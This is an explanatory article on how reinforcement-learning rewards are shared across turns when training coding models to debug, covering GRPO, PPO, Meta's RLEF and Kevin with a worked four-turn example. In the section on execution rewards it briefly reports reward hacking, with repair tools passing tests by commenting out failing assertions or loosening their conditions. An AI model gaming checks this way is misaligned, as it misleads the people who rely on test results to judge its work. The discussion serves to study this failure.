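# Credit assignment in multi-turn debugging: how rewards are shared across the attempts that fix a bug

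## The problem of sharing credit across a debugging session

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action in a sequence contributed to the result. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a score and adjusts. It now affects the training of language models to repair software, because a coding assistant seldom fixes a hard bug with its first edit. The assistant guesses, runs the program, reads the error and guesses again, and it may also ask the user questions. When the tests finally pass, the people training the assistant know that the session succeeded, but they must still decide which steps to reinforce.

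A *turn* is one reply or action by the assistant, together with the response it gets from a user or from running code. A *session* is the whole sequence of turns on one bug; research papers usually call it a trajectory, rollout or episode. Sessions can be long. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from software repositories, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models.

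### How a language model learns from rewards

A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good replies. In both stages the model imitates. In reinforcement learning the model, which the literature now calls the *policy*, writes its own replies and something scores them. An update to the model's parameters θ then makes some of what it wrote more probable and some of it less. In the simplest version the update moves θ in the direction

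$$\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the text so far, $a_t$ is what the policy wrote next, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability it gave to writing that. $A_t$ is the *advantage*: how much better things went than expected. A positive advantage raises the probability of $a_t$, a negative one lowers it, and a larger number means a harder push. The usual algorithms also cap the size of each update and penalise drift away from the starting model. Credit assignment mostly comes down to which number to put in for $A_t$ at each turn.

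The score itself can come from a script that runs tests. Where no test covers the quality in question (whether a question to the user was a sensible one, say), developers often train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how good a reply is. People find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), so annotators see two replies $y$ to the same prompt $x$ and pick the better. The reward model gives each reply a score $r(x, y)$, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the winner $y_w$ to the loser $y_l$:

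$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a lead of two points raises the higher-scoring one's probability to 88%. Developers fit the reward model by choosing the parameters that make the annotators' actual choices most probable, which means maximising the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs. Each pair pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, strongly if the reward model ranked them in the wrong order and only slightly if it already scored the winner much higher. In practice, the reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

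The formula uses only the difference between two replies' scores, so adding five to every score changes no prediction. Since both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, even adding a different constant for each prompt changes no prediction. Each turn of a debugging session has its own prompt, so comparing possible replies within turn 2 and within turn 4 does not by itself show how much the reply at turn 2 was worth relative to the one at turn 4.

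An advantage also needs an estimate of what to expect, and the two algorithms that dominate this field get it in different ways. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) has the policy attempt the same prompt $G$ times and compares the attempts with one another. The DeepSeek-AI team (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give the advantage of attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ as

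$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If the policy tries to fix a bug in four sessions and succeeds in one, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful session an advantage of +1.73 and each failed session −0.58. Standard GRPO applies a session's advantage to every token the policy wrote in it. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages in groups where nearly every attempt succeeds or nearly every attempt fails. A single success among sixteen attempts, for example, would get +3.87. If all the attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the bug contributes nothing to training.

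PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second model alongside the policy, called a value function or critic, which predicts the remaining reward from the text so far. The algorithm listing in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) trains the critic by minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. In the simplest version, a turn's advantage is the reward that followed it minus the critic's prediction just before it. Other versions also compare successive predictions, which is temporal-difference credit. Because the prediction changes during the session, PPO can give different turns different advantages even when the only reward arrives at the end.

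Using predicted rewards to share credit works only if the predictions are accurate. The DeepSeek-AI team argue that predicting a final reward from a partial answer is inherently difficult, and harder still in long outputs, where the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. Debugging sessions consist largely of such revisions.

### A four-turn session

The following session is invented. A web service returns wrong totals, and 6 of its 10 tests pass.

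| Turn | What the assistant does | What running the code shows | Tests passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blames rounding and edits the rounding code | The totals are still wrong | 6 of 10 |
| 2 | Adds a log line | Two requests are sharing one list | 6 of 10 |
| 3 | Copies the list, but in the wrong place | A test that used to pass now fails | 5 of 10 |
| 4 | Copies the list in the right place | The totals are correct | 10 of 10 |

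Which of these turns deserve credit?

One answer is to credit every turn, since the session ended in a fix. GRPO does this when the session has a single reward. If this was the one success in a group of four, the wrong guess about rounding gets +1.73, and so does the edit that broke a working test. If one of the three failed sessions added the same log line at turn 2 and then ran out of turns, its log line gets −0.58. In *RIPPLE*, a method for training coding agents to recover from their own mistakes, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) object to uniform credit because it can reward a useless critique inside a successful session and penalise a useful correction inside a failed one.

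Failed sessions suggest that the second kind of misdirection is common. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated 1,184 failed runs by seven models working in a command-line terminal. In half of the runs, the decisive error that led to the failure had occurred by step 7. Half were unrecoverable by around step 12, and half showed visible evidence of the error by around step 16. "Unrecoverable" here means only that the annotators saw no later recovery. A uniform penalty on such a run punishes sound work before the decisive error, and sensible repair attempts after it, as much as the error itself.

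Uniform credit is still right on average. If log lines appear more often in successful sessions than in failed ones, then over enough sessions they will be reinforced more than discouraged. But this can take many sessions, because noise from the other turns obscures each turn's contribution. In one passage of the survey, Zhang estimates that the signal shrinks roughly a hundredfold in a session of a hundred turns. In another, Zhang says that no multiplier follows from length alone, which is the safer claim. The noise may be tolerable with four turns, but it probably hurts learning with 64.

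The opposite answer is to credit only turn 4, which fixed the bug. Turns 1 and 3 then get nothing, which is an improvement. But the log line also gets nothing, even though the fix at turn 4 made sense only because the log had shown two requests sharing a list. A policy trained this way has no direct incentive to look before it edits. It would do better to start editing right away, since only edits are ever rewarded.

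Zhang's survey draws distinctions that both answers miss. It separates *decision errors*, where the agent had enough information but chose badly, from *information gaps*, where no available action could have supplied the missing information, and *exploratory actions*, where the agent was right to look for information even though nothing improved immediately. Turn 2 is exploratory. Turn 3 is a decision error, but a small one, because the diagnosis behind it was correct. Turn 1 is harder to classify. The assistant did not know about the shared list, but it could have checked, so its mistake was to guess.

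The same survey also gives an exact meaning to "credit for a turn". Go back to the state just before the turn, replace the action with some alternative, let the same policy finish the session, and compare:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{the action taken}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{the alternative}],$$

with both averages starting from the same state. Suppose that after turn 1 the policy goes on to fix the bug 70% of the time if it adds the log line and 40% of the time if it does something else. The log line is then worth 0.3. Turn 1 might come out near zero, and turn 3 could even come out positive, if seeing the copy fail in one place points to the right one.

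Few trainers have enough compute to calculate this for every turn, and restoring "the same state" is hard. The bug in the example depends on two requests overlapping in time, which a transcript does not record. Zhang shows that when a hidden factor like this affects the outcome, it may be impossible to tell from the text, actions and rewards whether a turn even helped or hurt. Practical methods therefore rely on signals that take less compute to obtain.

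### Three signals, and what the policy gets to read

A *turn-level preference* is a human judgement that one reply is better than another at a given point in a conversation. After turn 1, an annotator might compare the log line with a second attempt at the rounding code, and a competent annotator would pick the log line. Turn-level preferences can therefore reward gathering information, which test counts cannot. However, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* that step-by-step preferences show which text is preferable at that step but cannot trace later success or failure back to earlier decisions. They are discussing research agents trained with DPO, a method that trains the policy directly on preferred and rejected replies. But the point applies to any annotator who judges turn 1 before turn 2 exists, when a confident explanation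 about rounding may look quite good.

An *execution reward* is a number computed from running the code after a given turn. If the number is the change in passing tests, which resembles a technique called potential-based shaping, the four turns earn 0, 0, −1 and +5. The log line scores the same as the wrong guess about rounding, and turn 3, which had the right idea, scores lowest. Test counts are also open to *reward hacking*, in which the policy earns the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) describes tools that got a test to pass by commenting out the failing assertion or loosening its condition.

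An *outcome-only reward* is one score for the whole session, usually based on whether the final code passes the tests. These often include *hidden tests*, which the policy cannot see and so cannot simply tailor its code to. This signal stays closest to what developers want and doesn't require judging intermediate turns. But as Shu, Chong and colleagues observe in *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026), two agents can reach the same result by very different processes, and a pass/fail label does not distinguish them. Outcome-only reward is still the common default. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Reward Design*, which proposes turn-level rewards instead, describes GRPO and PPO for multi-turn agents as typically relying on sparse final rewards alone.

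The execution reward is easy to confuse with *execution feedback* because both come from running the code. Execution feedback is the text the policy reads before its next turn, such as error messages, failed tests, and the output of the log line. An execution reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to compute advantages, and the policy never needs to see it. A policy may read execution feedback at every turn and still receive its only reward at the end, for solving the task. *RLEF*, a training method from Meta (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), works roughly this way. The policy receives test results as text after each failed attempt and a single pass/fail reward at the end of the session.

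In *RIPPLE*, Xu and colleagues run tests after every edit during training. They hide the results from the agent and use them to help decide which of its recovery attempts should share in the session's advantage.

When the session succeeds, the update raises the probability of turn 4's edit given everything the policy had read by then, including the log output from turn 2. So the policy can learn to act on such output even though nobody scored turn 2. Whether it also learns to produce the output depends on how much of the final reward reaches that turn.

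### Persistence and recovery

Two habits matter most in a session like this one. *Persistence* is continuing to work on an unsolved bug in a way that raises the chance of fixing it. *Recovery* is dropping a wrong hypothesis after evidence against it and reaching a correct fix. In the invented session, the assistant shows recovery when it gives up on the rounding hypothesis after turn 1, and persistence when it sticks with the shared list after turn 3 even though fewer tests pass. A training rule that penalises turn 3 heavily could teach a policy to abandon correct hypotheses at the first setback.

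Any useful measure of persistence and recovery has to distinguish them from behavior that only resembles them. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* describes tools that repeatedly generate nearly the same patch with cosmetic changes, such as a renamed variable, which looks like persistence. It also describes "blind strategy switching", where a tool drops its approach after one failure and tries something unrelated, which looks like recovery.

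The most direct way to measure persistence is to limit a model to one turn, then two, then three, and record the share of bugs it fixes under each limit. Individual sessions are a poor guide because those that succeed and those that fail can look much alike until the last rounds. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) followed the small model Llama 3.1 8B on short programming problems. The model failed one problem with assertion errors for three rounds before producing a correct program, and failed another with assertion errors on all five attempts.

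Across many problems, the gains tend to come early. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), which tested more recent models including GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.5, found that repair without outside guidance resolved most of the recoverable problems within two passes. After that, the models kept making similar changes in the same places. The paper argues that the remaining problems are not harder and that the model's own reasoning had become the obstacle. This is difficult to establish, because the problems a model still hasn't solved after five passes are by selection hard for that model, and *How Many Tries Does It Take?* found several problems that none of its tested models solved.

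*The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) models the effectiveness of attempt $t$ as $E(t) = E_0 e^{-\lambda t}$, where $E_0$ is the share of problems solved at the initial attempt and λ is the rate of decay. Effectiveness halves every $\ln 2 / \lambda$ attempts, so at λ = 0.7 each attempt achieves about half as much as the one before. A low λ indicates persistence only if $E_0$ is reasonably high, because a model that solves almost nothing at a steady rate also has a low λ. The total share of problems solved may also rise over a session only because the model gets more chances. The natural comparison is therefore with the same number of *fresh starts*, in which the model begins again from the original problem without the earlier conversation.

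The simplest measure of recovery is the share of failed first attempts that the policy later fixes, which Gehring and colleagues count turn by turn. It separates later repairs from first-attempt successes, which a final success rate combines. Suppose one model solves 60 bugs out of 100 at its first attempt and 10 more later, and another solves 40 at first and 30 later. Both end at 70, but the first model repaired a quarter of its failures and the second repaired half. However, the measure doesn't distinguish correcting a misspelt variable name from giving up a wrong hypothesis about the bug.

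Xu and colleagues count a correction as a *functional recovery* if it repairs at least one failing test and repairs more tests than it breaks. The invented session qualifies because, between the log line and the end, four failing tests start to pass and no passing test breaks. If the measurement stopped after turn 3, it would show no recovery. A stricter version also requires that the agent noticed the problem at about the right time, diagnosed it correctly and then acted on the diagnosis.

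The remaining measure is the similarity between successive attempts. Gehring and colleagues use chrF, which scores how many short runs of characters two texts share. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) uses the ratio of matching text between consecutive programs to measure *anchoring*, a model's tendency to stay close to its own earlier wrong attempt. When small code models were shown their failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it (similarity above 0.95), compared with 2% to 14% when they retried without seeing it.

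High similarity between attempts is not always a fault. The same paper found that its larger models anchored about as strongly but were harmed less, because their failed programs were better starting points. In the invented session, the programs after turns 3 and 4 might differ only in the position of one line, and a similarity score would not distinguish that step from the worst kind of repetition. Low similarity is no better as a target, since a policy can achieve it by switching strategies blindly. Similarity is informative only alongside the success figures, where it can help show whether a policy that keeps failing is stuck on one idea or jumping between unrelated ones.

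## One reward at the end of the session: Meta's RLEF

Gehring and colleagues released RLEF (reinforcement learning from execution feedback) in 2024 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. They also retrained with several parts of the method removed, one at a time, so their results show fairly directly what a model can learn from a single reward at the end of the session.

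### How a session runs

The tasks come from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. Each problem has a written description, public tests and hidden tests. The public tests supply the feedback, and the problems used for evaluation typically have only one. Because the other tests are hidden, the policy cannot pass by copying the expected output from an error message into its next program.

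1. The policy reads the problem and writes a complete Python program.
2. The system runs the program on the public tests. If they all pass, the session ends.
3. If any fail, the system adds a message to the conversation. For each failed test it gives the input and then either the expected and actual outputs, the error trace, or a note that the program ran out of time or memory.
4. The policy writes a new program with the whole conversation in view. It gets three attempts at most.
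5. The system runs the last program on all the tests, public and hidden, and computes the reward.

The reward at turn $t$ is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the session ends and every test passes} \\ -1 & \text{if the session ends and any test fails} \\ -0.2 & \text{if the turn contains no valid code.} \end{cases}$$

Gehring and colleagues added the −0.2 penalty because, in early experiments, the policy sometimes produced invalid code in turns before the last. The reward also includes the usual small penalty for drifting from the initial model.

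The −0.2 penalty is harmless in a programming contest, but it would matter in ordinary debugging. A turn that only asks the user a question contains no code, so it would receive the penalty however good the question was. A turn that adds a log line avoids the penalty because the program still runs. The logged text would appear in the next message as part of the actual output, but the turn would use up one of the three attempts.

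The *return* of a turn is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end of the session. Many algorithms multiply each reward by a discount factor γ for every turn of delay. With γ = 0.9, a success at turn 4 would count as only 0.73 at turn 1. RLEF sets γ = 1, so the success counts in full at every turn. This favours persistence, but it also means that a policy earns as much for repairing a wrong first program as for getting it right the first time.

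### Scoring the four-turn session

RLEF uses PPO, with an unusual division of labour. The policy chooses one token at a time, as always, but the critic makes just one prediction per turn, from the text immediately before the policy starts writing. Every token in the turn gets the same advantage,

$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} r_i - V(c_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the conversation so far, $V(c_t)$ is the critic's prediction and $T$ is the last turn.

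Suppose the session about the wrong totals is allowed four turns instead of three, and its final program also passes the hidden tests. Every turn contains valid code, so every turn has a return of 1 and an advantage of 1 minus the critic's prediction. Suppose those predictions are 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 before the four turns. Since success is worth +1 and failure −1, they correspond to success probabilities of 60%, 55%, 80% and 75%.

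An alternative rule, *temporal-difference credit*, gives each turn the change in the prediction from just before that turn to just before the next. The last turn gets the final reward minus the last prediction. The table shows both rules, first for the session as it happened and then for a version in which turn 4 fails and the session ends with a reward of −1. It leaves out the drift penalty and the normalisation that RLEF applies to advantages afterwards.

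| Turn | Prediction before it | RLEF, success | Temporal difference, success | RLEF, failure | Temporal difference, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: wrong guess about rounding | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| 2: log line | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −1.1 | 0.5 |
| 3: copy in the wrong place | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −1.6 | −0.1 |
| 4: final edit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

When the session succeeds, RLEF reinforces all four turns. The log line gets the most reinforcement, but only because the predicted reward was lowest just before it, and the wrong guess gets almost as much. Temporal-difference credit goes mainly to the log line and the final edit, because the predicted reward jumped after the log output and the session ended better than predicted.

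RLEF's advantage for a turn is the sum of the temporal-difference credits from that turn onward. The wrong guess gets −0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.8, which includes the credit for the log line and the fix that came after it.

If the session fails, RLEF gives the log line −1.1, a misdirected penalty like the one uniform credit produces. Temporal-difference credit still gives the log line 0.5 and penalizes the last edit instead.

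As with uniform credit, such penalties even out over many sessions. If the critic's predictions are accurate, 80% of sessions succeed once the log output appears, so the log line's average advantage under RLEF is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.5, the same as under temporal-difference credit. The wrong guess's average advantage, calculated the same way, is −0.1. But in any one session its advantage is either 0.8 or −1.2, and it takes about a hundred sessions for the noise in the average to shrink to 0.1. If the critic is right, temporal-difference credit gives the wrong guess −0.1 in a single session.

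More sessions cannot make up for an inaccurate critic, though. A critic that could not interpret the log output might go on predicting 0.1 after reading it. The log line would then get zero every time, whereas RLEF would still give it 0.5 on average. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, worked out this trade-off and introduced a way to choose a point between the extremes. Writing $\delta_t$ for the temporal-difference credit of turn $t$, they use

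$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Setting λ = 0 gives pure temporal-difference credit, and λ = 1 gives RLEF's rule. At λ = 0.9, with γ still at 1, the scores in the successful session are 0.63, 0.82, 0.35 and 0.50, so the wrong guess still gets a high score. Schulman and colleagues consider bias a worse problem than variance because it can make training produce a poor policy even with unlimited data.

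It is unclear which setting is best for debugging. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Turn-PPO* that λ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 worked well for agents that buy products in a simulated web shop. These values are practical only because they apply once per turn. A session has thousands of tokens, so even a slight discount per token would leave almost no credit for the early ones.

Better evidence supports making one prediction per turn. When Gehring and colleagues had the critic predict at every token instead, the 8B model (8 billion parameters) solved 13.7% of test problems, down from 16.0%. Turn-level prediction also did better in most of Li and colleagues' comparisons. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, their larger model earned an average reward of 3.74 with turn-level prediction and 2.90 with token-level prediction. They suggest that token-level critics do worse because the text grows by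 a single token when the policy writes but by a whole block when the environment replies.

More recently, *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined the two levels. The turn's advantage sets the average credit for a reply, and token-level advantages raise or lower the credit for individual tokens. In the web shop this reached 72.8% success, against 59.8% when the same kind of critic supplied only turn-level advantages and 67.4% when it supplied only token-level ones. So RLEF's critic was probably better than the usual one, but using one number per turn may discard useful information. None of these later tests involved fixing code.

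### Results on CodeContests

Gehring and colleagues trained two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The table shows the share of the 165 test problems solved in one session of up to three attempts with feedback.

| Training | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 10.5% | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning on successful sessions | 10.0% | 27.2% |
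| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 10.9% | 32.9% |
| RLEF | 16.0% | 40.1% |

For the fine-tuning, the released 70B model attempted each training problem in 100 sessions. Gehring and colleagues kept the 313,639 sessions that succeeded and trained models to imitate the last program in each. This in effect credits only the turn that fixed the bug, and it did not help on the test problems. Imitating every program in the successful sessions worked slightly worse, probably because most of the extra programs were wrong.

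Reinforcement learning on single attempts, with the same algorithm but no feedback shown to the policy, accounts for 5.4 points of the 70B model's 12.6-point gain. A fair part of the improvement therefore came from getting better at contest problems. The other 7.2 points required training on whole sessions.

The same point is clearer when we compare the results with independent attempts. Before training, the 70B model solved 27.4% of the problems with three attempts and feedback, and 26.2% with three separate attempts at the original problem, so seeing its own failures added only 1.2 percentage points. After RLEF, the figures were 40.1% and 30.3%, a difference of 9.8 points.

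The 8B model's results are more confusing. RLEF raised its score with feedback, but its score from independent attempts fell from 11.8% to 9.7%. *MusaCoder* (2026), a paper on training models to write code for graphics processors, says that rewarding only the final or best attempt encourages weak first attempts and heavy reliance on feedback. That could explain the drop, because under RLEF's rule, a policy that gets better at repair loses less reward by starting with a bad program.

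However, the other results don't fit this explanation very well. The 70B model's independent attempts improved, as did the 8B model's on the 117 validation problems. The 8B model rose from 9.4% to 16.2% there, close to the 17.2% it reached with feedback. Its validation results suggest that it learned mostly to write better programs, while its test results suggest that it learned mostly to repair them. Both sets are small, so neither pattern is strong evidence. The evidence that RLEF teaches repair comes mainly from the 70B model, which gained a lot from feedback on both sets.

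Two further experiments with the 8B model help show where the learning comes from. In one, Gehring and colleagues kept the reward rule but removed the test results from the conversation, so the model wrote three programs in a row without seeing what had gone wrong. It solved 10.9% of the test problems, about the same as with no training. Without the test results, the model could not learn from the final reward how to fix its errors.

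In the other experiment, they trained a separate repair model. They took 1.48 million failed programs from the single-attempt training, paired each with a randomly chosen correct solution to the same problem, and fine-tuned a model to turn the failed program into the correct one. Together with the single-attempt model, it solved 12.6% of problems, an improvement but well short of RLEF's 16.0%. A random correct solution often takes a different approach from the failed program, so the model may have learned to replace programs more than to repair them.

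### The random-feedback test

Before RLEF training, the models barely changed their programs after a failure. They often returned exactly the same code, even when a message pointed out the error. After training, they made much larger edits and recovered more often from every kind of error, including wrong outputs, crashes and timeouts.

Larger edits could mean that the policy has learned to work out from the feedback what was wrong and change that. They could also mean it has learned that repeating itself never helps, and that three different programs have a better chance than three copies of one. The second habit would also raise scores and look like recovery, but it wouldn't require reading the feedback.

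To tell these apart, Gehring and colleagues gave the trained models feedback from the wrong problem. After each failed attempt, they picked another problem at random, ran an incorrect solution to it on that problem's public tests, and showed the policy the resulting feedback. Everything else stayed the same, so the session still ended as soon as the policy's program passed the real public tests. A policy that only varies its guesses should do about as well as before, and one that relies on the feedback should do worse.

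Random feedback lowered *pass@1*, the probability that a single session ends in a correct program, and the drop grew as the models got more turns. It only slightly lowered *pass@10*, the probability that at least one of ten sessions ends in a correct program.

The drop in pass@1 shows that the trained models use the content of the feedback. They repair a program fairly reliably when given the right message but often fail when given the wrong one. The small drop in pass@10 shows that they could still solve most of the problems given more chances. Gehring and colleagues conclude that, without useful feedback, the models resort to trying a series of different programs, some of which happen to be correct. RLEF seems to have taught them both to use feedback and to vary their programs when the feedback doesn't help.

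The contrast between the two measures is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because part of it follows from how pass@10 is calculated. If a session solves a certain problem 40% of the time with true feedback and 20% with random feedback, pass@1 falls by 20 points, but pass@10 falls only from 99% to 89%, since ten tries are usually enough either way. Any change that made sessions less reliable would produce a similar pattern, whether or not the models were guessing more widely.

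Random feedback is also worse than no information, because a message about a different problem describes faults that the program doesn't have. A model trained to act on such messages may try to fix those faults, so some of the drop in pass@1 could come from misleading feedback rather than the loss of useful feedback. A cleaner control would use a message with a similar format but no information.

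İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, ran a control of that kind on much smaller models without repair training. Each of the 290 cases was a problem that a model had already failed eight times. The models solved 15 more cases when shown the failed program with facts from the tests than when shown the same program with generic filler in the same layout. This supports the view that the content matters, although the difference reversed in a small separate sample. Showing the facts and code also did no better than asking again from scratch, with 26 cases solved each way.

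Models may not need much detail in the feedback, either. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) reports the highest repair rates with test feedback, at 66.6% after one attempt, but much simpler feedback remained competitive. In the random-feedback test, the policy still received the information that its last program was wrong, which may help a lot if it has learned to try something different after a failure.

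### Longer sessions and harder problems

Although RLEF trained the models on sessions of three turns, with true feedback each increase in the turn limit raised the chance that a session would succeed. But extra turns use up attempts that could have gone into new sessions. When Gehring and colleagues fixed the total number of programs and varied the turn limit, five turns gave the best results and ten gave no benefit. A budget of 100 programs allows at least twenty sessions of five turns, or ten sessions of ten. After the fifth attempt, starting again was at least as good as continuing. Later work on repair has examined this comparison more closely.

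The gains also shrink with larger budgets. With 100 programs per problem and ten final submissions, the 70B model improved from 50.3% to 54.5%, a much smaller gain than with three attempts. Gehring and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning made separate sessions more alike, even though programs within a session became more varied.

Debugging is easier in CodeContests than it usually is. Each problem is short and self-contained, and the answer is a single program, so the bug can't be in another file. The problem statement and the failed test contain almost everything the policy needs, so it has little reason to use a turn to gather information. Actions like adding the log line in the invented session are rarely needed on this benchmark. The method also requires tests, which somebody may have to write first in real projects. Gehring and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and others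 have since trained on repairs in real repositories with test results as the only reward.

RLEF's scores are now out of date. In 2024 the 70B model beat AlphaCodium, a system built on GPT-4 that had solved 29% of the test problems with a budget of 100 samples. Two years later an OpenAI system solved all five algorithm problems at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, and no human finalist came close, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, where the best human contestant scored 498.27.

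The NVIDIA work also suggests that a model can now learn to use feedback without reinforcement learning on multi-turn sessions. On the 2025 olympiad problems, five rounds of submissions and scores raised the larger model's result from 343.9 to 502.0. Ficek and colleagues had added only fine-tuning to that model, using examples that included a stronger model improving its earlier programs. In 2024, imitation had failed to teach the Llama models to use feedback, perhaps because the example sessions came from a model that was itself poor at repair.

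Their smaller model did go through reinforcement learning, with a single reward of 1 or 0 for each program and outputs of up to 255,000 tokens. This raised its olympiad score only from 46.7% to 48.5% of the available points. Ficek and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the small gain, including that the model was already strong before this stage and that it is hard to assign credit across so much text from a single final reward.

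## Passing credit back from later attempts to earlier ones: Kevin and MURPHY

When a session's only reward comes at the end, training has to separate useful turns from useless ones by averaging over many sessions or relying on a critic. Developers can often get more information with little extra effort by running the tests after every turn, which gives each program its own score. But, as with the log line in the invented session, that score can be a poor measure of how useful the turn was. Kevin and MURPHY, two training methods from 2025, therefore pass part of a later program's score back to the turns before it. Kevin does this along a single sequence of attempts, while MURPHY generates several repairs of each failed program and compares them.

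### Kevin: a score for every program

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), for example to multiply two matrices. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming its GPUs. They started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, and used tasks from the KernelBench collection. Each task supplies a reference program written with PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and the model must write a kernel that produces the same outputs faster.

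After each attempt, the model receives either an error message or, if the kernel was correct, its speed relative to the reference. Training sessions last four turns and continue after the first success, so a turn may repair a bug or speed up code that already works. Keeping all of the model's reasoning would take 50,000 to 100,000 tokens within a few turns, so Baronio and colleagues keep only the earlier kernels, their results and the model's short summary of each change. Each turn becomes a separate training example with its own reward.

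The score of a kernel depends on its running time $T_{\text{kernel}}$ and that of the reference:

$$S = \begin{cases} 0.3 + \dfrac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}} & \text{if the kernel is correct} \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if it is not.} \end{cases}$$

A correct kernel that matches the reference's speed scores 1.3, and one that runs twice as fast scores 2.3. An incorrect kernel scores 0, however close it came to being correct. The 0.3 bonus for correctness is a compromise. With a bonus of 1, the model concentrated on correct kernels and explored fewer ways to speed them up. With no bonus, its reward also stopped rising.

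### From scores to credit

Baronio and colleagues first tried two simple rules. One gives each turn the score of its own kernel. The other gives every turn the best score in the session. (They preferred the best score to the last one, which RLEF uses, because a risky late optimisation can break a kernel that worked.) They then settled on discounted credit, in which a turn earns its own score plus a reduced share of later ones, and compared two versions of it:

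$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad R_t = \max_{i=t,\dots,T} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the score at turn $i$. To apply these rules to the session about the wrong totals, give each program 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, so that the scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1.

| Rule | Turn 1: wrong guess | Turn 2: log line | Turn 3: copy in the wrong place | Turn 4: fix |
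|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Session's best score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 |

The sum and the maximum give the same rewards here because only one program scores above zero. The same is true of any debugging session that uses this kind of pass/fail score and stops at the first working program. The choice between them matters for tasks like kernel writing, where work continues after the first success.

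Discounting gives earlier turns partial credit, and gives more to turns closer to the fix. The log line that revealed the cause of the bug gets 0.16, while the misplaced copy, which broke a working test, gets 0.4 because it came one turn later. If the assistant had added the log line first and then guessed about rounding, the guess would have earned 0.16 and the log line 0.064. Closeness to the fix is often a reasonable proxy for contribution, since an almost correct program tends to come just before a correct one. But it gives less credit to diagnosis, which tends to come early.

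The same thing happens with real kernels. The blog post *Kevin-32B* (2025) describes a session in which the first kernel ran at 0.6 times the reference's speed and the second at 4.27 times. The third gave wrong results, the fourth turn failed because the model's reasoning ran too long, and the fifth kernel ran at 9.61 times the reference's speed. Summing with γ = 0.4 gives these five turns 2.98, 5.20, 1.59, 3.96 and 9.91. The failed fourth turn therefore earns more than the first, which produced a correct kernel.

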